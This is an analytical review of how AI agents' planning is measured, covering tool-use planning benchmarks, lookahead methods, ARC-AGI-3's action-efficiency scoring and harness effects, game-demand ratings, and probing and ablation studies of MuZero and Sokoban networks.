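Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested 12 somewhat newer models on 4,209 cases that involve choosing and using software tools. Here, producing a whole plan was harder than producing the next action. GPT-5 produced a correct whole plan in 74.5% of cases and correct next actions in 77.4%, while GPT-4o scored 19.5% and 57.6%.

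"Step by step" means different things in the two studies, which may be why their results seem to conflict on which condition is harder. Sun and colleagues gave the model a record of a partly completed task and asked for the next one, two or three actions, so it never had to continue from its own earlier mistakes. In the other study, the model had to complete the entire task, and its first illegal action ended the attempt.

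Sun and colleagues found that models succeeded less often as they were asked for more actions at once. They conclude that models are better at reacting to the latest observation than at keeping several future actions consistent. A simpler explanation is that a model asked for three actions has three chances to go wrong. If it gets each action right with probability p and its errors are independent, it should get all three right with probability p³.

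| Model | One action correct | Three actions correct | Expected from p³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 70% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 51% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69% | 33% | 32% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 60% | 21% | 22% |

The two smaller models do almost exactly as well as this calculation predicts, while Gemini 3 Pro does better than predicted and Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse. Overall, the decline resembles Ord's account of long tasks, in which small chances of failure add up, so it needn't reflect a special weakness in looking ahead.

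The benchmark also adds useless tools, breaks useful ones and includes impossible tasks. The useless tools lowered GPT-5's score from 77% to 55% for whole plans and from 85% to 79% for next actions. When a tool broke, Gemini 3 Pro switched to the intended substitute 78% of the time and GPT-4o 42% of the time. Switching is useful, but a stored rule for handling errors could produce it.

The impossible tasks come closer to testing foresight because they differ in where the obstacle lies. A careful reader can see immediately that two instructions contradict each other, but to notice that a necessary tool is missing, the agent has to realise that a later step will need it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% of the contradictory tasks but only 16% of those with a missing tool, while GPT-5 refused 80% and 75% respectively. A language model did most of the marking in this benchmark, so small differences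 between models are less reliable than they would be if a validator had done it.

### Tempting first moves

Unlike these measures, the traps that Wang and colleagues set in networks of linked facts directly test whether an agent passes up an immediately attractive option for a later gain. Their method, FLARE, simulates routes up to three steps long, has a language model score each route as a whole, and passes the scores back to the first step. It then takes one step and repeats the process. The table compares FLARE with three simpler methods.

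| Way of choosing the next link | Enters a trap on the first step | Average step of first error | Finds the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score now | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The first row results partly from how the test defines a trap. A link counts as a trap only if it ranks near the top on the score that the short-sighted method maximises and leads somewhere much worse than another link does. Any method that follows this score is therefore bound to be vulnerable to traps.

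The experiments with a forced first step, described in the opening section, are more informative, but only when that step was correct. All the methods then did equally well, so the difference between them lay in choosing the first step. That choice was a large part of the task, since most questions required between one and four links. Every method failed after a wrong first step, but this proves little, because some traps made the answer unreachable.

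Wang and colleagues support the experiments with three propositions. The first is the opening section's result about agents that follow fixed scores.

The second proposition extends this to beam search. Suppose the search keeps the eight highest-scoring partial routes. In the proof, it chooses among nine worthless first steps that each score 1 and one good first step that scores 0. It keeps eight of the worthless steps and discards the good one, which is the only step that leads to the reward. A wider beam doesn't help, because adding enough worthless steps always causes the same failure.

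The third proposition is that lookahead can succeed where scores alone fail. An agent that simulates one further action after each option finds the reward and chooses correctly.

Another of their results shows that lookahead of a fixed depth has the same weakness further out. If an agent adds up only the rewards of the next k steps, a test designer can repeatedly place a reward just beyond its view. In a task of H steps, the agent can then miss at least ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ rewards, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 31 steps and a view of two, it can miss at least ten. The results therefore distinguish agents by how much of the future their evaluation covers, and simulation is only one way to cover it.

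A score that already contains long-run value is another, like the cached values in the maze. Wang and colleagues explicitly don't assume that their scores contain long-run value, and their propositions are correct for scores that don't. The propositions describe short-sighted agents, and we don't yet know whether a language model is one.

The first proof fixes the scores before building the environment, which is reasonable if a score depends only on the current state and the action. But a language model usually reads a description of the task first. If the description says that the less attractive door leads to the reward, the model may score that door higher. To apply the proof to such a model, one would have to show that its scores don't depend on what it has read about later steps.

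The experiments also assume that written reasoning is greedy, because the method that represents reasoning is defined to pick the highest-scoring next action. The comparison shows that the same model does better when a program around it simulates routes, which is useful to anyone building such a program. It doesn't show what a model does when it reasons freely. A model could plan in text by writing down where the left and right doors lead and comparing the two before it acts.

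The choice of models also limits the conclusion. The analysis of traps relied mainly on LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model. The accuracy comparisons included larger models, such as GPT-4o, but none had the long-reasoning training that current leading models have.

One result in the FLARE paper illustrates how little a success score separates planning agents from reactive ones. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the agent with FLARE completed 77.8% of its tasks. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which wrote out thoughts before acting, completed 77.4%. The difference amounts to about one of the 200 tasks used to test FLARE.

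Forcing the first action is still a good way to examine an agent whose workings are unknown. If forcing a correct first action greatly improves its results, its own first choices were causing many of its failures.

### The route taken and the plan on paper

A success rate counts finding four of five requested reviews as a failure, the same as finding none. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, therefore propose measures of the agent's whole trajectory, which is everything it does during a task. They recorded how people completed 794 tasks on websites and compared two kinds of agent with those records. An agent that chose one action at a time succeeded in 38% of the tasks and stayed closer to what people did. An agent that wrote a full plan first did better on technical measures, such as selecting page elements, where its accuracy was 89%.

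Such measures can reveal detours, repeated steps and recoveries from mistakes, which matter to users. They don't show how the agent chose its actions, because an agent acting from habit can follow the human route exactly. Shahnovsky and Dror liken the one-action-at-a-time agent to breadth-first search and the agent with a full plan to depth-first search, but both comparisons are too generous. A breadth-first search keeps its alternatives and explores each of them further, while the one-action-at-a-time agent forgets them once it has acted. A depth-first search backs up when it reaches a dead end, but a plan that the agent writes once has no branches to go back to.

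Changing an agent's situation reveals more about its strategy than describing its route in greater detail. In *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025) recommend that AI researchers use a method from the study of animal behaviour, in which they change the environment, observe how the agent's actions change and infer its strategy.

Even when an agent writes out a plan, testers still have to infer whether the plan guides its actions. A model might write a plan and then respond to each new screen without using it. It might also choose a first action and then write a plan to fit it.

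To test whether an agent's actions depend on its plan, researchers can change only the plan and see whether the actions change. Sun and colleagues ran a similar test. They had models write a plan and carry it out, then revise it after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro and carry out the new version. In τ²-bench, a test of agents that talk with users, the revision raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of correct plans from 43% to 83.5%, but its average reward rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. For GPT-4o, the share of correct plans rose from 35% to 65.5% and the average reward from 0.56 to 0.63.

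The plans evidently had some influence, but when the number of correct plans nearly doubled, the results improved by only about an eighth. The agents may have worked around bad plans or failed to carry out good ones. The criticism could also have supplied useful hints, which would make the plans seem more influential than they were.

In a stricter version, the examiner inserts a mistake into the agent's written plan. Suppose the plan says that a key is in the kitchen, and the examiner changes this to the garage before the agent reads it back. An agent that relies on the plan will go to the garage. If it still goes straight to the kitchen, it isn't relying on that line, although it may have worked out the route again without writing it down. To check that, researchers have to examine the model's internal computation.

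## Counting actions in unfamiliar games

In the planning tests in the previous section, a model is given the rules and must produce a plan. ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives the player neither the rules nor the goal. It compares the number of actions a player needs with the number that people needed. François Chollet, a co-founder of the Foundation, designed it to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, an approach he proposed in 2019. It is also the leading attempt to make a general intelligence score reflect planning, because an agent that acts before it works out what to do loses credit for every wasted action.

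### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. No text explains what the keys do, which shape the player controls or how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says a player therefore has to explore, build a model of the game, decide what to aim for, and plan how to get there.

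Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so knowing that green means "go" doesn't help. They also checked that random play succeeds at most once in 10,000 attempts, although introductory levels can be easier. In the first level of a game called ls20, random play wins once in 355 attempts.

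There are 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. The Foundation tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps the other 55 for its annual competition. *Schema* (2026), which presents an agent that infers a game's rules as a program, used only the public games because the other two sets aren't available for general academic research.

### How the score works

Ten members of the public tried each game. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that every person can. For each level, it ranks the people who finished from fewest actions to most and takes the upper median as the human baseline. If five people finished, the baseline is the third-lowest count.

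If the baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, the agent's score for the level is

(h/a)².

An agent that takes 100 actions on a level where a human takes 10 earns 1%. One that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, whereas an unsquared ratio would give it 50%. The maximum for a level is 115%, which stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the last is worth 29% of the total and the first about 5%. The Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions, when finishing the level would earn only about 4%.

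The rules changed slightly after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described a baseline set by the second-best of the ten players and a maximum of 100% per level. The change may explain why the article reported a score of 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, while the Foundation's April report gives 0.50%.

### Why free thinking favours planning

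Only actions that affect the game count toward the score. A model can write pages of reasoning, run a program or simulate thousands of moves before pressing a key, and its score will be the same as if it had pressed that key immediately.

Suppose a level shows a maze with a direct route of 20 steps, and the human baseline is also 20. Each wrong turn adds 10 steps to enter and leave. An agent that traces the routes on the picture before moving takes 20 steps and scores 100%. An agent that walks into three dead ends before finding the way takes 50 steps and scores 16%. If the test measured only whether they finished the maze, both would score 100%.

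The same rule also leaves out prior training. An agent that has already learned a good response to this kind of maze also takes 20 steps, without tracing anything. Counting actions therefore penalises trial and error during the test but not before it.

The comparison with people is also uneven. Participants received $5 for each game they solved, however many actions they used. People often find it easier to press a key and see what happens than to think about it first, whereas a model reasons before every action anyway. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Part of the difference may come from people having had little reason to save actions.

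### Good exploration and clumsy play

The score combines actions used to learn how the game works with actions used to carry out a solution, so two very different agents can earn the same score. Suppose again that the shortest solution and the human baseline are both 20 actions.

The first agent spends 12 actions on small experiments, pressing each key and touching each kind of object to see the effects. It then works out the ideal route and takes it, for a total of 32 actions. The second agent heads for whatever looks most promising, without ever experimenting. It bumps into things, turns round and reaches the exit, also after 32 actions. Both earn (20/32)², or 39%.

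The order of their moves would suggest a difference, but the score leaves that order out. Even the order wouldn't show whether the first agent planned its route. If the exit is visible once the agent knows the rules, it may need very little lookahead, and just walking towards the exit would produce the ideal 20 steps. The second agent may have planned carefully with a mistaken idea of the rules. Exploration can also involve planning, if the agent works out which experiment it would learn the most from.

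Later levels help separate these two agents. Suppose the second level has the same rules but a new layout, and its shortest solution and baseline are again both 20 actions. The first agent already knows the rules, so it takes 20 actions and earns 100%. The second agent is as clumsy as before and earns 39%. Because the second level counts double, their combined scores are 80% and 39%. This is a good reason to reuse rules across levels and to look at the score for each level as well as the total. But the second level separates agents that have learned the rules from agents that haven't, and an agent that has learned them might apply them through simple habits rather than planning.

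The Foundation also records an "optimal playthrough" for each level, its estimate of the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands the game. It uses the gap between this and the best first attempt by a person to measure how many extra actions exploring takes. Reporting the same split for AI agents could be useful, with one count for actions before the agent first states the rules correctly and another for actions after.

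The public games are an extreme case of different processes earning the same score. The Foundation released a program that earns 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists 100% for Tycho, an agent that has a program of the game's rules built and tested, then uses this world model to plan. The Foundation doesn't report public-game scores on its official leaderboard for this kind of reason.

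*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) makes the general point that a model's efficiency relative to humans describes its behaviour but does not establish its underlying ability to adapt. A model whose moves resemble a person's may not have formed the same ideas or revised the same guesses.

### What trial and error achieved

Before the full release, the Foundation ran a 30-day preview competition in the summer of 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. The winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% on the hidden games and completed 18 levels. It used a small neural network to predict from the current picture which actions would change it, so the agent could concentrate on those actions.

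This prediction covers only the next step and does not include whether a change is good. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, scored 6.71%. It built a graph of the pictures it had seen and the moves between them, which amounts to a small world model of the places it had already visited. According to the Foundation, both entries explored as many actions as possible so that they might reach a winning combination by chance.

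*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people played the preview games over 3,900 times and mostly succeeded, so trial and error was far behind human play. Trial and error still won the competition, even though the test was meant to penalise it. Seven months later, the leading language models scored below 1% on the full benchmark, which used different games. The results therefore don't show that StochasticGoose was better than the models, but scoring around 10% on such a test evidently doesn't require much foresight.

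### From below 1% to 100%

The scores of commercial models rose from almost zero to the maximum within 2026. The table combines figures from *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results*, ARC Prize's article on GPT-6 Astra and two news reports. Scores depend heavily on the harness around the model. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories.

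| Model | Month in 2026 | Official or standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

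ARC Prize announced its results for the year on December 4. Drawing on them, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, and gives the standard-harness scores for the last three models with both figures. Of the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead by 11 points on the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead by about 2 on the other.

*Results* gives a single figure for each model without naming the harness. For the recent models, that figure matches the higher column. Part of OpenAI's jump on this list, from 7.8% to 99.95% in eight weeks, comes from the change of harness. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra still scored eight times its predecessor's official 7.8%.

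Success on earlier ARC puzzles doesn't guarantee success on ARC-AGI-3's games. In ARC-AGI-2, a model must infer a rule from a few pairs of pictures, with nothing to explore. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Something that matters in the games is largely absent from the static puzzles. It could be foresight, but it could also be exploration or memory.

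Agents competing for the annual prize worked under much tighter limits, with no internet access and at most nine hours on one graphics processor. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that the winner of the first milestone prize in June scored 1.21% and that Banwait's later entry reached 16.53%. By December, Tufa Labs had won the competition with 72.56%, Faisal reports. The $700,000 Grand Prize remained unclaimed because it requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

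### Planning, memory or harness

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed the harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI instead ran the model with "retained reasoning", which keeps its chain of thought from one action to the next, and "compaction", which summarises old context instead of cutting it off.

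OpenAI's settings let the model keep what it had worked out in earlier turns. They did not make it better at working out consequences within a single turn, since the model was the same in both cases. In the official harness, a model might spend a long time deducing that a certain tile rotates its piece, press a key, and lose any part of that deduction it hadn't written in its reply. It might then repeat an experiment or abandon a good plan halfway.

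Forgetting alone can produce a difference of this size. The agent that explores for 12 actions and then follows the ideal route of 20 earns 39%. If the same agent, with the same foresight, forgets what it learned and has to repeat the exploration twice, it uses 56 actions and earns 13%.

Planning depends partly on memory. A ten-move plan is of little use to an agent that remembers only the first move, unless it can work out the same plan again each time. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns at the Tower of Hanoi, they moved discs back and forth without finishing. A single model that loses its earlier reasoning may do something similar.

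ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra are better evidence because they vary reasoning effort and the harness separately. The costs are for the whole set of semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

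On the standard harness, more reasoning raised the score by 24 points and nearly halved the cost, because the model needed fewer actions and therefore fewer calls. With the provider adapter, the model already scored 98.4% at medium effort. On the standard harness, then, the model probably spent much of its extra reasoning reconstructing what it had known a moment before. But the scores with the adapter are so close to the maximum that they could hide a real benefit from more reasoning.

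The harness effect is therefore mostly a memory effect, although the memory may include plans. An examiner could test this by varying what the model keeps between actions. In one condition, the model would see a full record of past pictures and moves but none of its earlier reasoning. In another, it would also see its last plan. If the record alone brought the score close to the maximum, the model must have been able to rebuild its plans when needed. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the competition's paper prize, built something close to the first condition. Faisal describes a system that gives a model its complete history and lets it search that history with code.

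Whether such help is fair depends on what the test is for. Chollet, as quoted by The Decoder, rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every user, if testers report them and the cost. This is a sensible distinction. People don't forget their reasoning after every key press, so a comparison with human players is fairer if the model keeps its reasoning too.

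ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves. This is more direct evidence of planning than the score is. As with the written plans in the previous section, a tester could alter one of the rules and see whether the model's next moves changed to match.

### Seeing the board

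Banwait argues that perception, not planning, determines scores on ARC-AGI-3. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro several forms of the first level of ls20, for which the human baseline is about 10 actions.

When the picture was written out as 4,096 numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions, kept running into walls and failed. When it received an image, it needed 12 to 24. A description of the main features reduced this to 12, and letting the model write search programs reduced it to 6. Under the scoring rule, 24 actions earn about 17%, 12 earn 69%, and 6 earn the maximum. The same model's score on this level can therefore vary widely depending on how it receives the picture.

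On a harder level of the same game, the model ran out of actions when it had only screenshots. It solved the level in 6 actions after reading a briefing on the objects and rules. Banwait concludes that the model had been able to plan all along.

The experiment shows that a low score needn't mean poor planning, but it is too small to support the broader claim. Each condition was a single trial with one model. Random play sometimes wins that first level, so the level can't require much foresight. The briefing on the harder level gave the model the rules as well as a clearer view, and discovering the rules is a large part of the test.

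The Foundation, by contrast, infers that models can see the board well enough. Its evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of the game TR87 without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, using the same picture format. But the Duke harness let the model run code on past pictures, which may have made up for poor perception. On another game, BP35, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without the harness. The Foundation also concludes from the contrast between the two games that a strategy tuned to known games may not carry over to new ones, and this conclusion is better supported.

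### Training on similar games

A developer can also tune the model itself, as the Foundation argues about its earlier puzzles. The developer asks a model to invent many tasks in the same style, has it solve them, and keeps the solutions that a program can verify. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning behind those solutions and repeats the process. After millions of tasks, few new ones will differ much from those the model has practised. It will need much less adaptation during the test, so its score will overstate how well it handles novelty.

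The Foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles represent colours by numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour. The model still correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta.

For ARC-AGI-3, the same method would mean generating lookalike games. A model trained on thousands of them might learn which shapes are usually doors or switches, and start each new game with good guesses. It would then waste few actions and score well. In terms of the maze in the opening section, it would have cached values for the kinds of situations it met in training.

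The hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones, and the designers checked that games differed from one another. They asked whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. These measures make it harder to prepare by copying the public games, though a developer with enough imagination could still cover many of the hidden mechanics.

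In the harness results, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% with the same training, so practice on similar games can't explain the difference between the scores, though it could still explain why both are so high. The Foundation's report dates from April, before any of the large gains, and doesn't show that any particular later model trained on similar games.

A third reply is that practice may teach a general method. An agent could learn to try each key once, write down the rules and search for a route, which would be useful far beyond these games. People who take the test have usually played games before, too. This reply somewhat supports the view that the model is intelligent, but it doesn't settle whether the model plans. Practice might have taught the model to search through consequences or made searching unnecessary, as it did for the reactive network that Labiosa and Hanna trained to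 copy a planner.

### Rating how much planning a game needs

*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, February 2026) tries to separate abilities by describing the games more fully. A language model wrote simplified versions of popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, and people corrected them, producing 100 games. Three annotators then rated each game from 0 to 5 on seven demands: visual processing, coordination in space and time, memory, planning, learning how the game world works, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

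The researchers had 106 people play ten games for two minutes each. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played the same games. The models received a description of each game and could keep notes. The game paused after every second of play so that the model could choose its next actions. Thinking time therefore again did not count against the model, but the score was the number of points earned in two minutes of play, with no direct penalty for extra actions.

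On a scale where the median person scores 100, the best model averaged 8.5. This average is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. A model that scored 100 on half the games and 1, the lowest value allowed, on the other half would average 10. All the models made almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games. If a model scored 1 on 35% of them, it would need to average about 27 on the rest to reach 8.5.

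The models did worst on games that relied heavily on memory, planning or learning how the world works. Their scores also clearly fell as a game's planning rating rose. Slow reactions don't seem to be the reason, because the models did about as badly on games that required little coordination, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy games.

Unlike ARC-AGI-3's total, these ratings show whether failures are concentrated in games where foresight should help. But they describe what a game seems to demand from a person. An agent that has learned good estimates may need very little search to solve a game rated 4 for planning, so success wouldn't prove that the agent planned.

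The demands also overlap. Games that require planning often require memory, and the models came close to human scores only on games that made a high demand on a single ability. Part of the apparent weakness in planning may therefore be a weakness in combining several abilities. To isolate planning, one would compare games with similar ratings on the other six demands. But seven ratings with six possible values each give 279,936 profiles, so 100 games will contain few close matches. A statistical model could estimate the separate effect of each demand, but it would need many more games to be reliable.

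This study tested models from 2025, well before systems reached 97% or more on ARC-AGI-3, so its percentages are out of date. Its rating method would still be useful for newer models. ARC Prize could rate its own levels the same way, then check whether the models that score 50 to 80% on the standard harness waste most of their actions on levels that require a long search or on levels that require remembering what they have already tried.

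## Agents whose workings are known or can be examined

The tests so far try to infer how an agent chooses its actions from its behavior. Researchers can check how well this works on agents whose method they know. Some programs have a search procedure that researchers can switch off while leaving the rest alone. If the score barely changes when they do, that score can't be used to tell whether an agent searches. Other agents are neural networks that nobody designed to plan. Researchers can read information inside these networks, alter it and see whether the agent then acts differently.

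### Switching the search off

MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, has both a stored policy and a search. Before each move, it uses a learned world model to simulate sequences of actions, guided by its stored policy and cached values. During training, the stored policy learns to copy the search results. Researchers can therefore run a trained MuZero on its stored policy alone.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) did this in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, using eight tasks that included Go on a small board, Sokoban, two Atari games and three tasks in controlling a simulated body. They also removed the search from different parts of training. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0 and the full program scores 100.

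| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
| Only to work out what the policy should learn | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| Throughout training, but not in the final test | 90.3 |
| Throughout training and in the final test | 100 |

Searching during training added more than 40 points, while searching in the final test added about 10. The stored policy had already learned most of what search could add. Only Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from search in the final test. Sokoban, which seems to require foresight, did not. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that many popular environments may not fully test an agent's ability to reason in sophisticated ways.

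Planning can also lower an agent's score. With 625 simulations per move, the agents scored a median of 4.7 points below their usual level, possibly because small errors in the world model built up. When the researchers replaced MuZero's selective search with one that tried every action in turn, performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. The new search relied on cached values that were unreliable for actions the stored policy rarely chose.

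This weakness also affects tests that change the environment. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Search with an accurate simulator helped, but the agents did much worse than they would have if they had trained on the new mazes. The experiments with animals rely on the assumption that a planner adapts to a change at once. These agents did plan, but the estimates that guided their search didn't suit the new mazes.

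Those results come from one program and mostly predictable tasks. In *MA-WAM*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with teams of agents. A stored policy generates short action sequences for the whole team. In the reactive condition, the team follows the first sequence. In the planning condition, the same policy generates eight sequences, a separate world model predicts the reward from each, and the team takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward before repeating the process.

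Planning improved the average result in 26 of 30 settings. Summing the scores within each family of benchmarks gives a gain of 14.4% in a simple world of moving particles, 2.8% in small StarCraft battles and 7.7% for simulated robots with several controllers. Zou and colleagues also report an average gain of 22%, but that average includes a 223% gain in one setting, where the score rose from 1.4 to 4.5. Without that setting, the average would be about 15%.

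The gain could have come from having eight proposals instead of one, so the researchers also let the team pick one of the eight at random. Choosing by predicted reward did better than choosing at random in 23 settings, which is good evidence that comparing futures helped. The reactive condition still involves some foresight, because the policy generates each proposal by imagining a short series of future observations, but it imagines only one future and has no others to compare it with.

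An outsider would still struggle to tell the two conditions apart by their scores. The next table shows results from one task, in which agents trained on records of play of different quality have to spread out over an area.

| Training records | Reactive | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Expert play | 111.6 | 118.2 |
| Medium play | 54.0 | 84.7 |
| Mixed play from an agent still learning | 34.8 | 55.7 |
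| Random play | 37.4 | 64.4 |

A team that plans scores 85 here, lower than the 112 of a team that doesn't, because the quality of the training records affects the score more than planning does. The score can indicate whether an agent plans only when the agents are otherwise equal, and an examiner can rarely arrange that for agents from different developers.

### Equal totals in a changing maze

Even when the totals are equal, a breakdown by condition may distinguish planners from reactive agents. Barták, Brom and colleagues (2013), in *Planning and Reactive Agents in Dynamic Game Environments*, built mazes of rooms joined by corridors with doors. Buttons opened some doors and closed others, and an agent knew what each button did. In one small example, the shortest solution leads away from the goal twice, and pressing the wrong button traps the agent. Doors also opened and closed at random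 during each run.

Four agents used standard planning programs and made a new plan whenever the old one failed. A greedy agent moved closer to the goal whenever it could and pressed a button only if that would open a door without closing another. An inactive agent waited until the way to the goal was clear.

| Map | Four planners, success rate | Greedy | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 rooms | 76–80% | 61% | 25% |
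| 7 × 7 rooms | 63–69% | 57% | 30% |
| 10 × 10 rooms | 46–51% | 56% | 32% |
| 13 × 13 rooms | 40–44% | 68% | 38% |
| All runs | 57–60% | 61% | 31% |

Over all runs, the greedy agent and three of the four planners were statistically indistinguishable. But the planners did better on small maps and when the random changes were slow or never opened a door, while the greedy agent did better on the largest maps and when doors often opened by themselves. The planners spent between a quarter and a third of their time computing, and a door could close before they finished.

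Barták and colleagues set longer time limits for larger maps, which gave the greedy agent more time to benefit from lucky openings. The pattern therefore partly reflects those limits, and it also depends on slow planning programs from before 2013. Their breakdown is still a useful model for other tests because it varies the conditions that should help one method and hurt the other.

### Three signs of planning

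In these examples, a programmer wrote the search, but a network might also learn to search through training. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network with no built-in world model or search procedure. Its memory cells form a grid that matches the game board, and its main version passes information through three layers three times before each move. They tested it mainly on Sokoban, where the player had to push four boxes onto four targets.

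Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour and looked for three signs.

The first sign is generalisation. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels it had never seen, while three networks with structures designed for planning solved between 56% and 84%. The network also lost only 3.5% of its performance when given seven boxes after training on four.

The second is learning from little data. When the researchers trained the network on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels, while a smaller version of the network did 33.5 points worse.

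The third is improvement with extra thinking time. The researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while its network kept running. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler network with memory didn't improve.

The first two signs are weak evidence of planning. Chapman's block-stacking program generalises to an astronomical number of arrangements without predicting anything, and a network can learn from few examples because its structure suits the task. The network discussed here applies the same operations to every square of the board, so what it learns in one corner works in the others.

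Improvement with extra thinking time is better evidence of planning, because an agent that only looks up stored responses can't use the extra time. But a network might also need extra steps for computations other than search, such as carrying information from one side of the board to the other, or rebuilding information it has lost, as GPT-6 Astra probably did in ARC-AGI-3.

The test can also miss planning. Guez and colleagues trained a deep network without memory as well, and it solved 96% of new levels. Standing still can't help such a network, because it carries nothing over from one step to the next. But Bush and colleagues later reported evidence, from the inner workings of a network of this type, that it plans in Sokoban.

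Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that the agent with memory takes extra time on its own. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. When the researchers first gave it six steps of thinking time, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent usually took the same route afterwards for at least 30 steps. Most of the circling therefore seems to serve as thinking time.

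The extra time also made the agent less short-sighted. Without it, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in levels that it solved only after six steps of thinking. This is consistent with the agent acting before it had finished a plan, but to confirm that, the researchers had to look for the plan inside the network.

### Finding and changing a plan in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues began with *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, or "never" if it wouldn't. Another did the same for the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. These probes did much better than similar ones that were given only the board, so the network had computed something that a simple classifier couldn't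 get directly from the board.

The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes changed while the network was running. In one example, the network first formed a direct route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. While the agent stood still for five steps, the predicted routes came to match its later behaviour more closely.

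A probe may find information that the agent never uses. It has the same limitation as the questions that recover a world model from an agent's choices: neither shows that the agent plans with what it knows. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the routes. They designed levels with a short way and a long way to succeed, and changed the activity g at selected squares to

g′ = g + w,

where w is the pattern that the probe associates with a particular answer. They added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with patterns from untrained probes.

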